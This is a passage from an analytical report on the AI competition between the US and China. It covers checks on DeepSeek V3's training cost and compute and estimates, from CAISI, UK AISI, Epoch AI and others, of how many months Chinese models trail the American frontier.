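where D is the number of training tokens, L the number of layers, n the length of text that the model processes at once, and d the count of numbers that represent each token inside the model. V3 has 61 layers and d = 7,168, and Press took n as about 32,000. With 14.8 trillion tokens the formula gives 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Press assumed that each chip performs 300 trillion operations a second and arrived at about 2.5 million GPU-hours, against the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. His cost came to $2.9 million because he priced a chip at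 $10,000 a year, a little over half of DeepSeek's $2 an hour. He concluded that V3 obeys the usual scaling laws and that its design found an especially economical place within them.

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, reached a similar result with a shorter calculation. Its *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) multiplies 37 billion active parameters by 14.8 trillion tokens and by six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To finish in 55 days, DeepSeek's cluster had to run at only about 23% of its theoretical maximum speed. If DeepSeek had exaggerated its efficiency, that percentage would be implausibly high. Epoch AI found it more puzzling that V3 cost so much than that it cost so little.

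Both checks rely on DeepSeek's own figure of 14.8 trillion training tokens. That figure is at least reasonable, since a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter gives 13.4 trillion for a model with 671 billion parameters. But neither check would show whether DeepSeek had secretly trained on twice as much text.

In early 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $1 million. DeepSeek later reported $294,000. The gap came mainly from settings that Epoch had to guess because DeepSeek had not yet published them. Epoch assumed 1,024 questions per training step and 64 answers to each, and DeepSeek later gave 32 and 16. Patel and colleagues had suspected that the first R1 paper left out the compute because it would reveal that DeepSeek had more chips than it admitted. The 147,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek eventually published do not suggest that it did,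 though this figure is also self-reported.

Some readers then repeated the mistake with the new figure. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* treated the peer-reviewed R1 article as vindicating DeepSeek's cost claims, although peer review of that article could not confirm V3's far larger training cost.

### V3's compute beside American models

Epoch AI also estimates the training compute of American models, and the quality of those estimates varies a great deal.

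| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and duration of training |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and training tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Parameters and training tokens |

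On these figures, V3 used about a twelfth of the compute of GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 405B. The Llama comparison is more reliable because Meta published its numbers. Meta used 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours, 11 times V3's total, to train Llama on slightly more text. DeepSeek's H800 chips had slower links than H100s, which could only hurt training efficiency, so the chips don't explain why V3 used less compute.

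Most of V3's saving against Llama comes from mixture of experts, since Llama's dense design uses eleven times as many parameters per token. DeepSeek's other methods helped V3 match or beat Llama despite using fewer parameters per token. V3 was therefore a large improvement on the best open-weight model of the time. The comparison is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not publish their designs. Patel and colleagues wrote that leading American laboratories had been using at least one of DeepSeek's methods, 8-bit training, for some time.

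The GPT-4o and Claude figures are much less certain. Epoch AI inferred them from the compute used by models with similar benchmark scores. That method assumes typical efficiency, but the question is whether some models were more efficient than others. When Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the average error was a factor of 2.2. The largest error among the named models was for DeepSeek's own V2, which the method put at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP against a true value of 1.0 × 10²⁴. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet were as unusually efficient as V2, it would have needed about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and V3's advantage would shrink from elevenfold to about 2.4-fold.

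The only direct evidence on Claude comes from Amodei, who wrote that it cost "a few $10M's" to train and that its training had not involved a larger or more expensive model. If that means $20 million to $40 million, V3's run was between 3.6 and 7.2 times cheaper, far from the twentyfold difference that headlines implied.

### Amodei's trend calculation

Amodei's essay accepts DeepSeek's $6 million at face value and argues that the price was ordinary for its date. It starts from the scaling curve, the relation between what a developer spends on training and how able the model becomes. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better algorithms and hardware shift this curve, so that after a twofold improvement the 40% model costs $5 million. He guessed that all such improvements together made a given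 ability about four times cheaper each year. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. American developers trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o up to a year before. At four times a year, a model of equal ability should now cost three to four times less.
2. V3 is weaker than those models by a factor of about 2 on the scaling curve, meaning that a model only as good as V3 would have cost half as much in the first place.
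3. Four times two is eight, so a V3 that cost eight times less than the American models would be exactly on trend.
4. The true ratio to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was smaller than that, so DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

He concluded that DeepSeek had produced a model close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older, for a good deal less money. He thought the episode mattered because it was the first time a Chinese company had demonstrated the expected fall in cost before anyone else.

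Dario Amodei's figure of 7 to 10 months is the gap between training dates. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, and DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024. The models were released six months apart, in June and December 2024, which is at or just below the short end of his range, though V3 came close to Sonnet without matching it everywhere.

The calculation can be written as one formula. If costs fall by a factor g each year, the older model has a lead of m months, and the newer one is weaker by a factor w, the saving to expect is

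g^(m/12) × w

If training costs fall fourfold a year, Amodei's own gap of 7 to 10 months between the models implies a saving of 2.2 to 3.2 times (4^(7/12) to 4^(10/12)). His "3–4x" needs a gap of 9.5 to 12 months. Doubling the saving to adjust for V3 being the weaker model (w = 2) gives 4.5 to 6.3 times, somewhat less than his eight.

Amodei also had an interest in the answer, because he runs a competitor of DeepSeek. He wrote the essay to defend controls on chip exports, and an unexpectedly cheap Chinese model had appeared to weaken the case for them. He did call V3's engineering genuinely innovative. But only Anthropic can check the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on which the final comparison depends.

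### How well the inputs stand up

The yearly rate is the most uncertain figure. Amodei's 2020 work suggested 1.68 times a year from algorithms alone, and his figure of 4 was a guess at the later, faster pace, including gains from efficiency and hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites several estimates, including a 2024 one by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is 2.7 times a year, with a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two to six. Four is within both ranges, but it is probably high for this comparison because it includes gains from newer hardware, and DeepSeek used a less capable version of a chip that American developers already had.

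Other work has produced much larger estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for pairs of models in which the later one matched the earlier on less compute. It found yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median near tenfold, using a method it describes as quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks only the model that has used the least compute so far to reach each level of ability. It therefore measures how little compute followers need to catch up, and its result depends on subjective weights for the different levels. The comparison is fair because DeepSeek was itself a follower, but a single developer that uses unusually little compute can determine much of such a trend.

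Progress may also not follow a steady yearly rate. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes that help more at larger scale could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training text. If so, part of the trend reflects growing budgets, and a company with a small cluster should have expected smaller gains. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gains may come from better training data rather than better algorithms, and notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten.

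Amodei's claim that V3 was weaker by a factor of 2 is not based on a measurement. He introduces it with "let's say" and calls it generous to DeepSeek. In the scores that DeepSeek published with R1, V3 beat GPT-4o on seven of eight tests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four. DeepSeek chose those tests, and Amodei says that Claude was much better at real-world coding in Anthropic's experience. Still, the claim that V3 was weaker than GPT-4o by a factor of 2 looks hard to defend.

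*Anthropic CEO*, a post on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing AI models, objects that the Claude model Amodei praises for coding was a later version of 3.5 Sonnet, informally known as 3.6, and not the one that was 7 to 10 months older than V3. If so, he took the age from one model and the superiority from another, which makes V3 look both later and weaker than a comparison with either model alone would.

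### Where V3 falls against the trend

The table below puts the different rates through the formula for a gap of 7 to 10 months.

| Fall in cost per year | Expected saving if V3 equalled Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Expected saving if V3 was twice as weak |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times (Ho and colleagues) | 1.8 to 2.3 | 3.6 to 4.6 |
| 4 times (Amodei) | 2.2 to 3.2 | 4.5 to 6.3 |
| 10 times (median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 3.8 to 6.8 | 7.7 to 14 |
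| 60 times (MIRI) | 11 to 30 | 22 to 61 |

The actual saving was probably 3.6 to 7.2 times in dollars, and about 11 times in FLOP if the estimate from benchmark scores is reliable. At the two lower rates, V3 was on the trend if it was half as strong as Claude, and ahead of the trend by a factor of about 2 or 3 if the two models were equal. At tenfold a year, V3 was on the trend or behind it, and it was far behind only at the most extreme rate.

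Compared with Anthropic, V3 was most likely on the trend or modestly ahead of it. Compared with Meta, it was far ahead, because five months of fourfold annual improvement would account for a factor of 1.8, and DeepSeek saved a factor of 11. Epoch AI guessed in early 2025 that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American laboratories in software efficiency. That is compatible with V3 being on the trend, because those laboratories would have been moving along the same curve with newer models not yet released.

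The difference between training a model cheaply and taking the lead cheaply matters for the argument that American restraint helps China. Falling costs let a follower reach last year's American level on a fraction of last year's American budget, but they do not by themselves let it reach this year's level with less compute than the leader, because the leader gains from the same improvements and spends the savings on larger models.

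### Chinese efficiency since V3

By 2026 the question had become whether Chinese laboratories could keep making up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) starts from a roughly tenfold gap in compute, as Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Better algorithms help a laboratory close such a gap only if its rivals don't get them too, and DeepSeek publishes its methods for anyone to copy. Testing new ideas also takes compute, which favours the richer laboratories. The essay suggests that training on the outputs of stronger models could cut the compute needed several-fold, but that all the ways of catching up combined probably wouldn't close a tenfold gap.

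*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute it took to develop 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and V3. By its estimate, half could have been developed on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. A shortage of chips is therefore a weaker barrier to invention than one would expect from the tenfold gap. However, the compute required doubled every year among the innovations that used substantial amounts of it.

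Prices are an imperfect measure of efficiency because they include the seller's profit. Epoch AI attributed most of the 27-fold difference between the prices of o1 and R1 to OpenAI's large markup and DeepSeek's willingness to sell near cost. Patel and colleagues pointed out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1. Its release did not alarm the markets. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a RAND finding that Chinese models cost between a sixth and a tenth as much to operate as comparable American systems, and attributes the difference to the efficiency that chip shortages forced on their developers.

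An American government test found a much smaller difference in cost. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), part of the US standards agency, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model with a similar overall ability score. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. On the problems that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper in five of seven benchmarks, and the results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

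The spread partly reflects how the two companies price their tokens. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of fresh input against OpenAI's $0.75, but $3.48 against $4.50 for output, and about a fifth of OpenAI's price for input that the system had already stored. Which model is cheaper therefore depends on the task. The choice of reference model also matters, because the filter excluded expensive American models by design and so ruled out comparisons that yield a ratio of six or ten. That filter was right for testing whether Chinese developers can sell a given ability for less than anyone else. V4 Pro did, by a moderate margin on most tasks, against a single American competitor. CAISI could not make this comparison at the level of the strongest American models because it had not yet tested a Chinese model that reached that level.

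## How far behind the frontier tests place Chinese models

When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the strongest American models were well ahead of it. Estimates published in 2026 put the gap at about three to nine months. The range matters because a pause by the United States alone could use up a short lead but not a long one. Much of the disagreement comes from which tests are used, whether developers could have seen the questions, and which models are compared.

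### Turning scores into months

A common way to measure a Chinese model's lag is to count the time between its release and the earliest date on which an American model scored at least as high on the same test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies the same rule to open-weight and proprietary models, using a composite of hard benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. The lag in months leaves out how far the leader has advanced since reaching the follower's current level.

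Chinese and American models seldom get the same score, so measuring the lag between them requires choosing what to compare. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three methods. The first compares the Chinese model with the nearest American model above it, which gives a shorter lag. The second uses the nearest American model below it, which gives a longer one. The third, which the blogger prefers, fits a smooth line through each country's scores and measures the distance between the lines.

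R1's measured lag depends heavily on this choice. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150 and R1 scores 139.3. R1's score falls between those of OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6), released in September 2024, and the full o1 (142.7), released on 17 December. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, so its lag is 34 days counted from o1 and 4.3 months counted from o1-mini. A straight line between the two American scores reaches R1's level in late October, which gives a lag of about 2.9 months. DeepSeek's published scores, which put R1 level with o1 in mathematics but behind it in science, are consistent with either end of that range.

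OpenAI had also announced a stronger model, o3, on 20 December 2024, but did not release it until 16 April 2025. The released o3 scored 146.8, about 7.4 points above R1. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so R1 was a little over six months of progress behind a model that OpenAI had shown a month before R1 came out. In Epoch AI's scores, the first Chinese model to pass o3 appears to be Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, nine months after o3's release and 13 months after its announcement.

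The index is less precise than its decimals suggest. Epoch AI scored DeepSeek-V3.2 at 144.6 in one edition and 146.5 in a later one, a difference equal to about seven weeks of frontier progress. A launch-day figure also shows a Chinese model at its closest to the frontier, since the gap then grows until the next strong Chinese release. Fitted lines average over these swings. Amodei's estimate of seven to ten months for V3 is a different kind of measure because he compared training dates.

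### CAISI's tests in 2025

In 2025, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, the May update of R1 (R1-0528) and V3.1. In November it added Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged the most capable Chinese model when it was released. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, with GPT-5 for comparison.

| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting software flaws) | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
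| Cybench (hacking contests) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 75.0 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 91.9 |

V3.1 came out two weeks after GPT-5. It was within eight points of GPT-5 on science questions but more than 30 points behind on hacking contests. Hacking and software repair are agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. DeepSeek's models were weak at these tasks long before V4. R1 solved only a sixth of the Cybench tasks.

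Scores can also depend heavily on how a test is set up. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, but CAISI measured 25.4%. Their GPQA scores for R1 were close (71.5% and 72.6%). CAISI has since noted that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, in the software that connects a model to its tools, and in how much text a model may produce. GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, leaves much less room for such differences. Agentic scores from different testers are therefore a poor basis for estimating a lag, even when the benchmark has the same name.

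Kimi K2 Thinking's lag varied by test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released five and a half months earlier, beat it on SWE-bench Verified (66.7 to 56.2) and Cybench (46.9 to 40.0), so it lagged by more than that on both tests. But it beat Opus 4 on GPQA and narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of the mathematics contests. CAISI called it only a modest improvement on V3.1, whereas Epoch AI scored it 6.5 points higher, equal to more than five months of frontier progress. On Epoch's index it falls between o4-mini and o3, which OpenAI released on the same day in April 2025, so its lag there is 6.7 months against either model.

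### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held out, meaning developers could not have trained on the questions. One was the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation's collection of abstract puzzles. A limited number of outside parties may have seen that set. The other was PortBench, which CAISI built. In it, a model is given a command-line program and has to produce a working version in a different programming language.

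To combine the results, CAISI borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Software then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table of successes and failures. In this formula the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ), so a fixed advantage in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that a 200-point advantage means about three times the odds of success.

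GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the day before DeepSeek's preview of V4, scored 1260. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, scored 999, and V4 Pro scored 800. All three scores have a margin of error of 27 or 28 points. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro gives it about 12 times the odds on a given task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves it in one attempt out of ten, GPT-5.5 should solve it in nearly six. But if V4 Pro solves it 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99% of the time, and a short test could easily miss the difference.

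CAISI then plotted the best publicly released models from each country by date, using 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and fitted a line to each country's frontier. The American line was about eight months ahead. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

DeepSeek estimates a shorter lag of three to six months, and on the benchmarks it chose to publish, V4 looks about equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The results on CAISI's nine tests show where DeepSeek's account differs from CAISI's. CAISI weighted the domains equally and the tests equally within each domain, so each weight is the test's share of the total when only these nine are counted.

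| Test | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 20% | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 20% | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 10% | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 10% | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience (research-level science) | 10% | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 10% | 96 | 91 | 90 |
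| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 99 | 94 | 96 |

On the last six tests, V4 Pro averages 88%, Opus 4.6 87% and GPT-5.5 92%. On the first three, the averages are 41%, 56% and 76%. Judging by the last six alone, V4 Pro is level with a model from February, as DeepSeek's figures also suggest. The first three carry half the weight in CAISI's estimate and account for most of the eight-month lag.

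Two things probably contribute to the split. Public questions and close variants of them circulate widely, so a developer can train towards them, intentionally or not, and V4 Pro did badly on both held-out tests. Models also score close to the maximum on the last six tests. When every model scores above 90% in mathematics, the results cannot show which is stronger.

*How far behind are open models* supports the first reason. It compares open-weight and proprietary models on public and private benchmarks and finds similar trends on both, but the public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling DeepSeek's three to six months would give six to twelve months, a range that includes CAISI's figure, although the factor is an average over other models and was not meant to be applied to this one.

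### Objections to CAISI's result

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and its result favors American companies. A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* took the held-out scores as a sign that DeepSeek had tuned V4 to public benchmarks, but also offered the less charitable reading that American models win "on benchmarks that only the US government can run". Testing agents involves many small choices, and a tester who overlooks faults in the set-up for some models can bias the outcome without fabricating any results. The commenter would not be surprised if a Chinese evaluation reached the opposite conclusion.

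CAISI took some precautions against this. It says it fixed its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have dropped tests on which V4 Pro did well. It ran the model on Nvidia chips it rented, with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to check that the model was working properly. Running the weights itself also avoided a problem that *How far behind are open models* raises about private tests. Testers often send private tests to outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a company that runs an open-weight model badly makes the gap look larger than it is.

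These answers cover only part of the objection. Fixing a test suite in advance does not stop a tester from choosing domains where its own country's models are known to be strong. The GPQA check shows that V4 Pro could answer questions normally, but not that it performed as well as it could with CAISI's standard agent software. CAISI had not yet published a full description of PortBench, so outsiders could not check that test. ARC-AGI-2 is a better answer to the charge of secrecy because a private foundation wrote it. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points on that test.

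The equal weighting is also debatable. Hacking made up a fifth of the total but was measured by only one benchmark, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's 32% score on it from a subset of the tasks. The statistical model also gives each system a single ability score, although V4 Pro is much better at mathematics than at hacking. Someone who cared mainly about science and mathematics could weight the same data toward those subjects and get a lag of two or three months. Someone worried about cyberattacks or automated programming would have good reason to keep CAISI's weights or give those areas more weight.

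The best check on CAISI's interest is whether testers outside the American government find a lag of similar size.

### Open-weight models and cyber skills

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best proprietary ones by an average of four months since January, up from its earlier estimate of three. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

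The lag of open-weight models can differ from China's lag, because OpenAI and Google have released some open-weight models and Chinese companies such as Alibaba keep some models proprietary. In 2026 the difference was small. On 20 April Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, and Alibaba released a proprietary preview of Qwen 3.6 Max, which scored 150.2. An open-weight lag for that year is therefore a fair estimate of China's.

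The four months still look short beside the gap in points. Open-weight models were on average eight points behind, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch compares the eight-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The two measures can differ because progress comes in jumps. A follower may match a level that the leader passed four months ago, while the leader has since improved much faster than usual.

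The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared open-weight models with proprietary ones on 70 separate hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Each model had five attempts at each task. The tasks range from problems for a technically trained novice to ones for experts with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

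UK AISI also used simulated company networks, in which a model must carry out a whole attack on its own. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new. UK AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also says its tests probably understate the open-weight models' abilities slightly, since it made no special effort to get the most out of them. Overall, it put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

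UK AISI and CAISI both found that V4 Pro was months behind the frontier. On long attacks, UK AISI's result is consistent with CAISI's estimate of eight months, but on short tasks it shows a smaller gap. Matching Opus 4.6, a February model, does not show that open-weight developers could keep the same pace, because UK AISI saw a large jump in hacking ability in April 2026 with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

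### Percentage gaps and easy tests

Some widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage difference in performance rather than as a length of time. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index 2026, reported that only 2.7% separated the top American and Chinese models. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, "the lowest on record".

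A percentage of a score is hard to interpret because it depends on where the scale starts. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 Pro scores only about a quarter more than the original GPT-4, despite three years of rapid progress between them. A 2.7% deficit on that index would be 4.3 points, or nearly four months at the frontier's recent pace. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro is 37% below GPT-5.5. The Stanford figure is therefore compatible with a lag of several months, but it doesn't show whether the lag is four months or eight.

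Tests that are too easy also make Chinese and American models look equal. *La IA china acorta distancias* (El Financiero, 2026) describes a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI had seven American and Chinese models build an online coffee shop from identical instructions. Most scored 100% for working features. That result is useful to the many businesses that need work of this difficulty, but a test that most of the models pass is of very little use for measuring the gap at the frontier.

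### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, reviving the talk of China catching up that had followed R1. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*, K3 placed third on a composite of nine evaluations, close behind GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, and Moonshot's own presentation ranked it first or second on most of six coding benchmarks.

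Other results depended heavily on the task. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 took first place on a leaderboard where people compare web pages written by different models, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. No Chinese model had led the leaderboard before. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, K3 solved about 39%, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic came close to 90%.

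Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested K3's hacking ability together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the final stage, which the best American models reached on 20 of the 41 flaws.

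On the 32-step network attack, K3 got to step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models finished six and seven times. The network had no active defenders, so real companies would be harder targets. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public cannot use the models without those safeguards. They also caution that K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than the other models' scores.

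Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, accepts that K3 narrowed the gap. But Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, also noticed a brittleness that the model's excellent scores would not suggest. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six, and expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. A preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index put K3 exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models, and K3's size accounts for much of the improvement.

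### Whether the gap has narrowed since R1

Later estimates mostly cluster around six or seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists open-weight models about seven months behind on a September 2026 test using photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. On hacking, to which Epoch AI applied its index in October, it lists them six to seven months behind, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the leading open-weight model. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put China's best models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecast in November that the lag could reach nine months.

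| Date | Estimate by | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Calculated from Epoch AI's scores | R1 with o1 and o1-mini | 1 to 4 |
| January to September 2025 | UK AISI | Open-weight and proprietary models, hacking | 6 to 10 |
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general index | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 Pro with the American frontier | 3 to 6 |
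| May 2026 | CAISI | V4 Pro with the American frontier, five domains | About 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and proprietary models, general index | 4 |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with proprietary models, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| July 2026 | thezvi | Kimi K3 with the American frontier, a judgement | At least 4, probably 6 |
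| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and proprietary models, furniture assembly | About 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 with proprietary models, hacking | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | 6.5 |

The general gap has not clearly narrowed since R1. R1's lag of one to four months is not comparable with CAISI's figure of eight, because it comes from R1's launch day and from a kind of model that OpenAI had introduced only four months earlier. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, tomwong001's personal notes on a chart that appears to be CAISI's, puts R1 at about 150 points and V4 Pro at about 800. In the notes, the Chinese line rises at about the same rate as the American one and runs six to nine months behind it. On that broader set of tests, China kept pace for 15 months without gaining ground. Qian makes the same observation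 about the 2026 evaluations, and notes that people still described China as catching up.

The evidence that the gap is narrowing is strongest in hacking, where estimates fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Epoch's later estimate of 6–7 months used a different method, so it does not show that the gap has widened again.

If the leading models start improving faster, a lag that stays constant in months can become a larger gap in ability. GPT-5.5, released 11 weeks after Opus 4.6, scored 261 points higher on CAISI's scale, which means its odds of solving a task were more than four times as high.

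## How much DeepSeek depended on American work

Chinese models have stayed roughly six to nine months behind American ones since R1. How much an American slowdown would shrink that gap depends on f in the formula L − S(1 − f), the fraction of each month of slowdown that Chinese developers would also lose. DeepSeek's papers and the accusations against the company are indirect evidence about f, because they show a good deal about what DeepSeek borrowed.

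### Published research, software and the example of o1

V3 is a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Google researchers also developed mixture of experts for large language models, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* cites their papers for both that design and the usual way of dividing work evenly among the experts. DeepSeek credits the idea of multi-token prediction to a 2024 paper from Meta, and it used a method from Microsoft to help split the training across chips. Nvidia had already published software for 8-bit training.

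American companies also published much of what developers know about how large a model to train and on how much text. OpenAI described the first widely used scaling laws in 2020, and Google's DeepMind revised them in 2022. V3 roughly follows the rule of thumb from that revision, 20 tokens per parameter.

Some of the work DeepSeek borrowed came from outside the United States. The Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology invented the method V3 uses to record the position of each token, and Meta uses the same method in Llama. One step in DualPipe, DeepSeek's scheduling system, came from a laboratory in Singapore.

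All these papers would still be available during an American pause, so DeepSeek's use of them is little evidence about f. New demonstrations matter more, and the most important one for R1 was o1. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked, and that results improved with more training compute and more time to answer. It did not publish the method, and it showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning. DeepSeek learned that the approach worked, but not how to do it. Knowing this still helps a laboratory with few chips, which can't run many failed experiments.

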